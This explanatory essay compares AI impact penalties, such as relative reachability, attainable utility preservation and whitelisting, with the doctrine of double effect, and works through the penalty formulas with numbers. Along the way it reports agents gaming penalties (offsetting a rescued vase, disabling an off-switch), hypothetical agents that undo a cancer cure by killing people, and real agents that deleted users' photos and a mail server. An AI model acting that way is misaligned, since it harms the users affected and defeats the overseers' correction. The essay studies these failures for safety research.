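# Intended Task Effects and Foreseen Side Effects: Impact Penalties Compared with the Doctrine of Double Effect

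## What are impact penalties, and what is the doctrine of double effect?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed its environment, to discourage needless damage. The doctrine of double effect, a much older principle of moral philosophy, holds that someone may sometimes cause a harm that they foresee but do not intend, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. Both rules distinguish an action's purpose from its side effects, and they do so in similar enough ways that a reader who knows one could take the other for a restatement of it.

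*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes two agents. The first has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. The second has to make an omelette. By default, both agents would do something irreversible. The first can avoid breaking the vase by taking a slightly longer route, but the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The designer would like a penalty that makes the first agent spare the vase and still lets the second break the eggs.

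### How a penalty works

The agent can break the vase without malice or malfunction, because of how it is trained. Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, a way of training software by scoring what it does. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training pushes the agent toward the actions that collect the most reward over time. If the reward depends on arriving quickly but not on the vase, a route through the vase that saves two steps scores higher than a route around it, and the agent takes the shorter one.

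*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argues that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain in its task. Subtracting reward for breaking the vase would leave out the many other kinds of damage a robot could do in a room, and it may not be feasible to list them all in advance. The paper mentions shorting out an electrical socket and damaging the walls.

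Similar damage now happens outside thought experiments. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways agents fail their users, describes how a folder with about fifteen years of family photos disappeared while Anthropic's Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent trying to keep a secret destroyed its own mail server, and its owner lost their email too. These agents are language models trained in a far more complicated way than the robot in the vase story, so the cases illustrate the pattern of damage but don't show that an incomplete reward caused it.

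Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing any change to the environment, and they gave two reasons this might work. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot's job is painting or cleaning, so one penalty might serve many tasks. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because side effects disrupt a status quo that may already reflect what people want. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind paper's first author, gave a more ambitious reason on the podcast AXRP (2021). Specifying everything that people value is hard, but an agent that keeps its impact low might avoid catastrophe even if it does something other than what its designers wanted.

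A penalty reduces the agent's reward for a change without forbidding it. A flat prohibition would be simpler, but Krakovna and colleagues reject it as a general solution because a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward. To compute a penalty, the designer has to choose a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with the agent's result; a deviation measure, which is the formula for how far the actual state is from the baseline; and a scaling parameter, which sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

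The starting state works badly as a baseline when the world changes by itself, though it looks like the natural choice. In one of the paper's test environments, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer while the agent has an unrelated errand nearby. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with the starting state as baseline and two of the three deviation measures tested, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But "doing nothing" has a clear meaning only in toy environments. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any given moment means a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee all over the seats would not count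 as damage.

A crude deviation measure checks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, so it assigns the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. In a plain-language account of the work, Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls the result a "what the hell effect": once the task has forced one irreversible act, the agent has no incentive to avoid more of them. A cooking robot that had broken its eggs could go on to wreck the kitchen without further penalty. The paper's alternative, relative reachability, averages how much harder it has become to reach each state the agent could have reached from the baseline. Every additional breakage cuts off more states and so adds to the penalty.

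The researchers tested this in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares, with a box blocking the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it. Agents with no penalty and agents under the crude measure took the shortest route, while agents under relative reachability took the longer one. The paper presents these results as a proof of concept. The exact measure requires comparing every pair of states, which is infeasible in any realistic setting.

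Only the scaling parameter remains, and the paper relies on it to distinguish breaking the eggs from breaking the vase. If it is set suitably, the penalty outweighs the small gain from a shortcut but not the large gain from an omelette.

Krakovna defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective, a definition missing from the machinery above. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it, but breaking the eggs is not. In this report, a task effect is a change that the person who set the task wants or that the task requires. The division therefore depends on the task, the designer's wishes and the available routes, not on the agent's own aims. Krakovna and colleagues head their discussion of the two cases "Intended effects and side effects", where "intended" refers to the designer's intention.

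### Double effect

In the doctrine of double effect, the intention that matters is the agent's. The usual starting point is a short article in the *Summa Theologiae* of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, available in English as CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Augustine had denied that a private person may kill in self-defense. Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends, and that an act takes its moral character from the intended one. Someone who fights off an attacker may both save their own life and kill the attacker. If they intend only to save their life, the killing is "beside the intention", and the defense is not unlawful on that account. But Aquinas holds that a defender who uses more force than necessary acts unlawfully, however good the intention. He also holds that a private person may never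 intend the killing, although a soldier or an officer of the law may, for the public good.

Aquinas may not have meant by this what later writers mean, though the usual account suggests he did. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan reviewed the dispute in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) and sided with the usual account. The dispute is about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he used the word only for a person's ultimate end, then he allowed a defender to kill deliberately as a means of surviving, which the modern doctrine forbids. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in 1937. Mangan replies that Aquinas lets public officials intend a killing only when they refer it to the common good, and so uses "intend" for a killing that is plainly a means. That seems a fair point, and it makes Mangan's reading the more reasonable one, but it does not prove it.

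Early in the sixteenth century, Cardinal Cajetan wrote in a commentary on this passage that both end and means fall under intention. He gave the example of a physician, who intends the patient's health and the potion that restores it, but not the weakness that follows from the medicine. For about another century, theologians applied the idea case by case, to war, scandal and cooperation in other people's wrongdoing. Then, in a treatise of 1647, Domingo de Santa Teresa stated it broadly enough to apply to all of moral theology.

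Mangan's own formulation is now one of the standard ones. A person may do something that they foresee will have a good effect and a bad effect if four conditions hold at once:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. The person has a reason for permitting the bad effect that is grave in proportion to it.

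The fourth condition is called proportionality. The second and third depend on what it means to intend something. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) gives the usual short definition, which is that to intend something is to choose it as an end or as a means to one's end. Philosophers tend to call any other effect the person foresees a "side effect", but penalty research uses that phrase for something different, so "byproduct" is a safer word here. A harm is a harmful means if the person brings it about because the harm, or the victim's involvement, helps them reach their end.

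Mangan regards the principle of double effect as a guide to prudent judgment and warns against treating it as a mathematical formula. He admits that moralists often apply it to identical cases and reach opposite conclusions. An impact penalty, by contrast, has to be a formula before a machine can use it.

Later accounts also require the agent to minimize foreseen harm and look for less harmful alternatives. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued for this requirement in 1977 for the conduct of war. An older Catholic formulation, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, already held that anyone who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. Under that rule, a robot that can cross the room without breaking the vase should do so, which is the result Krakovna and colleagues want.

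In the best-known example, a terror bomber sets out to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both raids are equally certain to kill the same number of people. According to the doctrine, the terror bomber acts impermissibly because the deaths are a harmful means of weakening the enemy. The deaths are a byproduct of the tactical bomber's raid, which would succeed just as well if every civilian were away that day. That raid may be permissible if the target is important enough.

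Many philosophers doubt that this difference in intention matters. Uwe Steinhoff, one of the critics whom Moschella answers, argues that the familiar pairs of cases also differ in other ways, and that when only the intention differs, the intuitive verdict is the same. Moschella replies that critics have separated the principle from the natural-law theory that gives it a rationale. The doctrine can be compared with impact penalties without settling this dispute, because one can work out how it separates intended from foreseen effects without first deciding that the distinction is important.

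Under the doctrine of double effect, foreseeing a harm without intending it is never enough to make it permissible, though the doctrine is commonly misread that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain and sincerely regrets the death, the treatment is indefensible, because relief from kidney stones is not nearly a grave enough reason and gentler treatments exist. Traditional Catholic teaching absolutely prohibits killing the innocent as a means, but not every version of the doctrine prohibits harmful means absolutely. On a secular version, a justification that is good enough for causing a harm as a byproduct may not be good enough for causing the same harm as a means.

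The distinction between intended and foreseen effects also differs from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a driver who hits one person while trying to avoid killing several has killed without intending a death. Someone who lets a child drown to inherit a fortune intends a death but only allows it.

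Research on impact penalties and writing on double effect have developed with very little reference to each other, so a comparison has to start from each field's own texts. The first question is whether the two distinctions classify effects the same way, so that an agent's task effects are also its intended effects and its side effects are all byproducts. For effects that are classified the same way, the second question is whether the two rules also treat them the same way.

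## How does scaling the penalty let an agent do its task?

An impact penalty does not come with a list of the changes that a task requires. In the design that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2018, broken eggs and a broken vase go through the same calculation, and the agent breaks the eggs only because the omelette earns enough to cover the penalty. At each step the agent receives

total reward = r − β · d

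Here r is the task reward for that step, d is the deviation of the actual state from the baseline, and β is the scaling parameter. If β is zero, the penalty has no effect on the agent's behavior. As β rises, fewer actions bring more reward than penalty, and eventually the agent does best by doing nothing.

### What the deviation measures count

Relative reachability builds on a simpler quantity, the reachability of one state from another:

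R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance stops mattering and R is just the best available chance of ever arriving. The deviation of the current state s from the baseline b is then

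d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The formula averages the drop in reachability over every state x in the world, counting any gain as zero, where |S| is the number of states. For example, if a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ = 1, an action that makes two of them permanently unreachable has a deviation of 0.2.

The main rival measure is attainable utility. It replaces the list of states with a set of n auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals that someone might want the agent to pursue:

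d(s; b) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

Vᵢ(s) is the most reward an agent starting from s could collect under goal i. Because of the absolute value, this measure penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) explain in *Conservative Agency* that an agent about to be shut down can achieve more if it disables its off-switch, and a measure that counts only losses would let it do so without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, with doing nothing as the baseline, agents disabled the switch under loss-only measures but not under absolute ones. They add that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable changes.

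Turner and his co-authors call their method attainable utility preservation. Its full reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where λ does the job of β. PENALTY adds up, over all the auxiliary goals, the absolute difference between what the agent could attain after action a and what it could attain after doing nothing for one step. SCALE is the total it could attain after doing nothing. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a proportion of the agent's existing abilities, so the size of the auxiliary rewards no longer matters.

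In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then earn nothing under any auxiliary goal, so PENALTY equals SCALE. Dividing one by the other gives 1, so the total reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. The penalty therefore applies in full to the task the designers built the agent to do, and if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes it.

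### The eggs and the vase, with numbers

Krakovna and colleagues argue that, because the task reward reflects whether the agent has achieved its objective, balancing it against the penalty can distinguish intended effects from unintended ones. This works only if β is in the right range. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shortcut gains 2 units of reward and breaks a vase, with d = 0.2, while an omelette earns 50 and breaks eggs, with d = 0.3. The agent spares the vase if 0.2β is more than 2, so β has to exceed 10. It makes the omelette if 0.3β is less than 50, so β has to stay below about 167. Any value in this wide range produces both results the designer wants. The rewards are realistic for this research, since the Box world gave 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step.

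Suppose the shortcut is worth 40, perhaps because the robot is working in a busy restaurant, while the vase and its deviation stay the same. The robot then spares the vase only if β is above 200, but this makes the penalty for the eggs more than 60, so the robot doesn't make the omelette.

| Effect | Reward gained | Deviation d | Agent causes it if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, small shortcut | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
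| Eggs | 50 | 0.3 | about 167 |
| Vase, large shortcut | 40 | 0.2 | 200 |

The last column is the reward gained divided by the deviation, and for isolated choices like these, this ratio alone determines which actions a given penalty scale rules out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a general version for a closely related penalty. It shows that the agent always falls back on its baseline action when the scaling parameter is at least as large as the highest such ratio over all situations and actions. Scaling the penalty can therefore separate task effects from side effects only if every task effect has a higher ratio than every side effect. That may well hold in a given environment, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

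Still, the formula indirectly reflects whether an effect is necessary. The agent can reach its goal without breaking the vase, so breaking it gains only the reward that a detour would lose. Breaking eggs gains the whole reward for the task, because there is no other way to make an omelette. Necessary effects therefore tend to bring larger gains than avoidable ones, which is why the method works in the original two cases. It stops working when avoiding the vase would lose the agent a lot of reward, even though breaking it is still unnecessary. The calculation doesn't include the agent's reasons for causing an effect, so the balancing looks more like the proportionality condition of double effect than a test of intention.

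The two cases get worse when they occur in one job. If the robot can take the shortcut on its way to making the omelette, it has three options: do nothing, which scores 0; make the omelette and spare the vase, which scores 50 − 0.3β; or make the omelette and take the shortcut, which scores 90 − 0.5β if the deviations simply add up. Taking the shortcut scores highest when β is below 180, and doing nothing scores highest when β is above 180. No value of β makes the robot do what the designer wants, which is to make the omelette and spare the vase.

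Timing can also upset the balance. In another of the 2018 test worlds, the agent earned 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is rewarded once for saving the vase but penalized at every later step because it is intact. Several versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The solution was to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, so that the agent is penalized for a change only once, at the same time as it is rewarded.

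### Four ways to choose the number

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trial. They trained agents with eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the value with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a second score, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designer wants, including safety. On the invented figures with the small shortcut, this search would select 30 or 100, and either would be fine. But it would find them only because somebody had already specified in the hidden score that a broken vase is bad and broken eggs are not. A designer who could do that for every environment could put it in the reward and skip the penalty. The search makes more sense as calibration, if a value chosen in worlds where the designer knows the right answers also works in new ones. The 2018 experiments didn't test that, since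 they used a separately chosen β for each penalty in each world.

Two years later, the same group stopped using the hidden score to choose β. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the highest β that still lets the agent complete its current task. This rule is appealing because it gives as much protection as the task allows and requires no judgment about which effects are bad. In the kitchen with the small shortcut, it would raise β toward 167 and spare the vase. With the large shortcut, it would still leave β below 180, and the agent would break the vase. The designer would get no warning, because the rule checks only whether the agent made the omelette.

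In that paper β multiplies a bonus instead of a penalty. The agent imagines that a second task, drawn at random, will start from wherever the first one ends, and it earns extra reward for being able to do it:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of drawing task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that task's goal from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before then. An agent that breaks a vase loses the bonus for every future task involving the vase. On its own, this bonus would reward the agent for taking the sushi off the conveyor belt and keeping it for later, so the final version gives credit only for future tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In a world without chance events, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability. If a goal is n steps away from the actual state and m steps away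 from the baseline, the bonus is the smaller of γ^n and γ^m, and the penalty is γ^m minus the bonus. Since the agent can't affect γ^m, maximizing the bonus is equivalent to minimizing the penalty.

The paper compares its bonus with an older and simpler one, a reversibility reward, which rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. The reversibility reward fails in two of the paper's gridworlds. Box is the world from the 2018 tests in which the shortest route traps a box in a corner. Even on the safer route the agent can't restore the exact starting position, so it loses the reversibility reward either way and takes the faster route. In Soko-coin, the agent collects coins that disappear when it picks them up, with boxes standing in the way. Collecting the first coin is irreversible, so after that the agent has no reversibility reward left to lose, and it pushes boxes against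 walls to reach the other coins sooner.

| Bonus | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximated | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The figures are average side effects per episode. In these worlds the reversibility reward did no better than having no bonus, and no choice of β could have changed that, because scaling can't create a difference between two routes that the measure scores the same. When the task required nothing irreversible, as in a third world with a vase on the shortest path and a longer way around it, the reversibility agent avoided the damage every time. The exact future-task bonus got everything right except on the largest puzzle, where it ran out of memory. The approximated version, in which a small neural network estimated the reachabilities,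 still caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three for an unprotected agent, so it reduced the damage but was not a dependable safeguard.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were worried about far more powerful systems. Their formula has the same shape, U = u − μR, where u is the task utility, R measures impact and μ is the weight. But they put a ceiling on u, which the agent should be able to approach easily, and none on R. The agent will then never accept a penalty larger than the most it could gain from the task, however clever its plan. The ceiling also gives it less reason to take shortcuts. If the restaurant robot earns 50 for a served omelette and can't earn more by hurrying, no shortcut is worth a penalty of 40.

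To find μ, designers would start with a value so large that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this safe. The designers might spend a million steps in the range where the AI is inactive and then, with one more step, skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There may be no safe range at all, since the news that the AI had done something could itself affect economic policy or the future of AI research. The combined kitchen job has no safe range either. As β comes down from 300, the robot stands idle until 180 and then makes the omelette and breaks the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein's main response is to exempt chosen effects from the penalty instead of relying on the weight alone.

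In a 2018 essay, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner tried to give the penalty's scale a meaning that people can grasp. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and the impact of making that paperclip becomes the unit. Each penalty is an action's impact, measured in these units, divided by a budget that the designers choose. Because task utility runs from 0 to 1, the agent will never take an action whose impact exceeds the budget. To stop the agent from inflating the unit, Turner gives a prohibitive penalty to any action expected to raise it. The designers start with a small budget and raise it slowly until the agent is useful enough. Turner concedes that nobody knows what a larger budget will permit before trying it. The essay also includes a reader's objection that the scheme invites greedy people to keep raising the budget. Turner replies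 that there is no known way to find the lowest workable setting automatically without building in human values.

### Why tuning isn't enough

The experiments from 2018 to 2020 were toy demonstrations on tiny grids, with agents much simpler than current ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says that attainable utility preservation later scaled to complex environments. But greater scale doesn't settle how to choose the penalty parameter.

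Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that β usually has to convert units as well as set priorities, because rewards and deviations may be on different scales. If all the task rewards are multiplied by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten for the agent to behave as before. They also suggest thinking of β as a stand-in for a constraint: for a suitable β, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing reward while keeping its deviation below some limit. This view is often helpful, but some limits have no matching β. In the combined kitchen job, a limit of 0.4 on total deviation would produce an omelette and an intact vase, but no value of β would produce both.

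Their most telling example is a chemical plant where an AI is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that is switched off. Of the reactions that could make the product, the one with the least waste might release mostly toxic waste, while another releases a larger mass of harmless waste, such as oxygen. A high parameter keeps the plant idle, while a lower one lets it run and may result in the release of poison. Tuning the parameter cannot correct this because the deviation measure is based on the waste's mass and ignores its harm. Chaotic environments cause a similar problem. If every ordinary movement leads to a very different future, every action has a large deviation, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting or provides almost no protection.

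*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concluded that using a penalty well is an open problem even if the impact measure is correct. A penalty scaled too high is at least easy to recognize. *RLVP* (2026), which uses penalties to steer training, found that task success fell to zero in every run when agents trained on a penalty with no reward for outcomes. The paper calls this the "inaction trap", and an ever-larger β would lead to it too.

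### Recent designs

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the formula but penalizes harm instead of the total amount of change. It subtracts β times a harm rate, measured against a reference action, and interprets β as an aversion to risk. Penalizing harm addresses the chemical plant's problem in principle, but someone then has to define harm.

Overman and Bayati give up on finding the right parameter in advance. They adapt attainable utility preservation, which they say offers no principled way to choose λ, and adjust λ while the agent is working:

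new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The designer picks α, the rate of bad outcomes they will tolerate, and η, the size of the adjustments to λ. λ rises after a bad outcome and falls slightly after a good one. If the baseline action is always safe and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it, the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

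They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labeled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty and similar concerns. The penalty was the gap between those scores and the scores of the least unethical option. In one game, the unrestrained agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 10%, it committed violations at a rate of 10.9% and earned 49.0. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward 39.5, not far above the 35.0 it earned by always choosing the safest action. The rewards varied considerably over the ten runs, so small differences between them mean little, but the method clearly controlled violations.

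The loss in that experiment counts only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond the fewest that any available action would involve. This is close to Krakovna's definition of a side effect as an unnecessary disruption, but necessity here depends on the options at a single step rather than on what the task requires. If the mildest option is to abandon the quest, a violation needed to complete it still counts as avoidable. The designers also need to observe bad outcomes to correct for them, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

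Others replace the trade-off with a ranking. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing the task. The agent still adds the scores up, but the weights are far enough apart that a lower score can never outweigh a higher one. For impact and task, the condition is

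α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) · α₅

where α₄ is the weight on low impact, α₅ is the weight on the task, and the task reward always lies between −B and B. For the condition to guarantee priority, |c_min| has to be the smallest penalty that any real impact incurs. The largest possible swing in task reward is 2B, so even the mildest impact then costs more than the task could ever pay.

With B = 50 and a smallest deviation of 0.2, α₄ has to be more than 500 times α₅. In the earlier example, that means a β above 500, but making the omelette required a β below 167. Strict priority for low impact therefore brings back the flat prohibition that Krakovna and colleagues rejected, unless the impact measure doesn't count broken eggs. Nayebi's first theorem requires an impact penalty of exactly zero before the task counts for anything. In its one-round game, the agent's best move is to wait for a person's approval,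 which shifts the hard decision onto that person. In the multi-round version, any round with a nonzero impact penalty counts as a safety failure, even if a person approved the action. The ranking doesn't remove the tuning problem either, since designers still set the gaps between the weights by hand. Nayebi lists automatic calibration as future work.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts its own design with a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first. In that method, the agent works out how well it could do the task, then reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of task performance, called the slack. The paper's own design applies an acceptability constraint first, and the agent then uses its objective to choose among the options that pass.

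A slack can solve the combined kitchen job. The robot can earn at most 90 there, by making the omelette and taking the large shortcut. With a slack of 45, it can choose any plan worth at least 45, and the one with the least impact is to make the omelette and go around the vase. The same slack also works when the shortcut is worth only 2. But if another kitchen has a shortcut worth 60, a slack of 45 is too small to save the vase. Raising the slack to 60 saves it, but the robot may then stop making omelettes in the kitchen with the smallest shortcut, where it can earn at most 52.

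## How can a task's permitted effects be exempted from the penalty?

However the designer sets β, a penalty on total change still counts the results that the task was meant to produce. Most of what people want from a cure for cancer comes after the cure, when patients who would have died go on living. TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), describes an agent that cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low. (TurnTrout is the name under which Alexander Turner, who later developed attainable utility preservation, posts online.)

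Changing the penalty's weight, β, can't remove the agent's incentive to undo the cure's effect on the death rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cure earns 50 units of reward, the medical work has a deviation of 0.1, and the fall in the death rate adds 0.3. An agent that stops there scores 50 − 0.4β. If it then returns the death rate to its old level and leaves few other traces, it scores about 50 − 0.1β. The second score is higher for every β above zero, and the gap grows as β rises.

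A measure that tracked individuals instead of a death rate would penalize killing bystanders, but it would also count every surviving patient as a deviation. A reader of TurnTrout's post pointed out that such a penalty could lead the agent to cure a patient's fatal disease and then kill the patient.

This is offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step solved the problem there, and it would help here too, because once the patients are cured they will live by default. But it doesn't help if the agent blocks the result in advance. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine a system that must build its operator a house while keeping its impact low. Living in the house would affect the operator's career and the local economy, so the system might get a better score by building the house and keeping the operator out. If it installs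 a lock to do this before finishing the house, no single step results in anyone living there, and the step-by-step comparison produces little penalty.

An exemption makes all this unnecessary by removing named effects from the penalty altogether. It also solves the combined kitchen job, which no value of β could solve. With broken eggs exempt, making the omelette and sparing the vase scores 50 whatever β is, while taking the large shortcut as well scores 90 − 0.2β. Any β above 200 therefore produces an omelette and an intact vase, and β has no upper limit because the task no longer incurs a penalty. The designer now has to decide which effects to name.

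### Pink cars

Suppose someone tells a powerful AI to paint all cars pink and otherwise change as little as possible. People will notice that their cars are pink. If that counts as impact, the AI has a reason to interfere with their eyesight, so the designer exempts whatever follows from the finished task. But the AI might use paint made of nanomachines, microscopic robots that copy themselves and keep spreading after the last car is pink. Their spread also follows from the finished task, so it is exempt too.

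The designer could instead exempt only the consequences that people find acceptable. Someone would then have to specify which consequences those are, and avoiding that work was the main attraction of penalizing impact.

Taylor et al. suggest using causal structure to decide which effects to exempt. They define follow-on effects as those causally downstream of achieving the goal. For example, if the goal is to build a house, the operator living in it is a follow-on effect. They expect most follow-on effects to be intended and most other effects to be unintended, but admit there are exceptions. If the house is badly designed and eventually collapses, the collapse is downstream of building it, though nobody wanted it. Spending money on materials isn't downstream of the finished house, yet the operator will usually tolerate it. The spreading paint, like the collapse, is an unwanted effect downstream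 of the goal, so the causal rule alone would exempt it.

Another approach is to exempt only the effects that most ways of doing the task would cause. Almost any way of painting a car pink leads to its owner noticing, while very few lead to a plague of nanomachines. This seems to separate permitted effects from side effects correctly without a list of what people like. But it depends on how one counts "ways" of doing something, and sometimes the typical result isn't good enough. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to release less radioactivity than a typical shutdown would, and exempting the typical amount gives it no reason to.

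A less general method may be enough, because an ordinary task has only a limited number of further consequences that anyone wants. For a cancer cure, the designers could list as exempt that people feel healthier and that more people are alive and using resources, and penalize everything else.

### Listing permitted changes

TurnTrout's whitelisting allows a few kinds of change and penalizes all others. The agent divides what it observes into objects and keeps a set of probabilities for what kind of thing each one is. If it knocks over a vase, most of the probability for that object moves from "vase" to "shards", and the agent loses reward in proportion to the amount that moved, unless the whitelist includes that change. The agent can learn the whitelist from recordings of acceptable behavior, so nobody has to write it by hand. For example, a few cooking videos would add "egg to omelette"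 to the list but not "vase to shards".

Each whitelist entry permits a change in one direction only, so a designer can permit mending vases without permitting breaking them. In TurnTrout's view, forgetting a whitelist entry leads to a missed opportunity rather than unsafe behavior, whereas forgetting an entry on a list of forbidden changes would allow damage. TurnTrout tested the method in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, where agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly and had no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level without side effects. The simulation gave the agent objects already sorted into classes, so the result shows that the penalty works when the classes are right but doesn't test the harder task of classifying objects correctly.

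The classes can easily be wrong. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the agent loses no reward. An agent that comes to see a tiled floor as many separate tiles may stop treating their removal as damage to the floor. One reader asked how an agent could learn from a few examples that it may repaint any tile in any color, but not conclude that it may turn a green traffic light red just because it may turn a red one green. TurnTrout saw no way to make an agent generalize reasonably in such cases, but was unsure how serious the problem was.

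A whitelist also exempts a kind of change whether or not the task needs it. With "egg to omelette" on the list, the kitchen robot could turn every egg in the building into omelettes without penalty, though the customer ordered only one omelette. Breaking the extra eggs is a side effect on Krakovna's definition, because it is unnecessary for the task.

TurnTrout presented whitelisting as free of the offsetting problem in the cancer case. Another reader doubted this, because the whitelist would have to include all the important long-term consequences of a cure, such as longer life expectancy. TurnTrout attributed the problem to "clinginess", a whitelisting agent's tendency to prevent other people's changes as well as its own. Cured patients go on to break things, which isn't on the whitelist, so a clingy agent would probably cure people and then put them in stasis. TurnTrout expected a version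 without clinginess to avoid the problem, and later added a note to the post about a possible solution with its own drawbacks.

### Loopholes for a wanted effect

Armstrong and Levinstein exempt effects by changing what the penalty compares. In one of their measures, the designers describe the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is

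R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

X is the event that the AI is on, ¬X is the event that it never came on, and V_w is one possible set of values for all the variables. R is the most that the AI's being on changes the probability of any such set. To exempt the content of a message O that the AI sends, they add O to both sides of the comparison:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

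One method compares a world where the AI sent a message with a world where the same message came from somewhere else. The message's effects occur in both worlds, so they aren't penalized, but any effects the AI has by other routes still are. The designers also need a device that sends random messages when the AI is off, because otherwise the second world would be impossible.

The exemption covers everything the message causes, good or bad. A message that persuaded someone to build a weapon would incur no penalty, so Armstrong and Levinstein call this an unsafe output channel. They use the channel to confine the danger to one place.

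Their next loophole exempts success instead of the message. Suppose the AI's owners want stock market advice. If their fortune has grown tenfold a year later, they will announce that the advice was good, and this announcement, A, replaces O in the formula. The formula now compares getting rich on the AI's advice with getting rich by luck. The ordinary consequences of wealth cancel out, but a tip that made the owners rich by wrecking a country's economy would still show up as a difference, because lucky investors don't usually do that. Armstrong and Levinstein don't discuss pink cars, but their formula comes close to exempting only the typical consequences of a finished task, where "typical" means whatever tends to accompany A when the AI is off.

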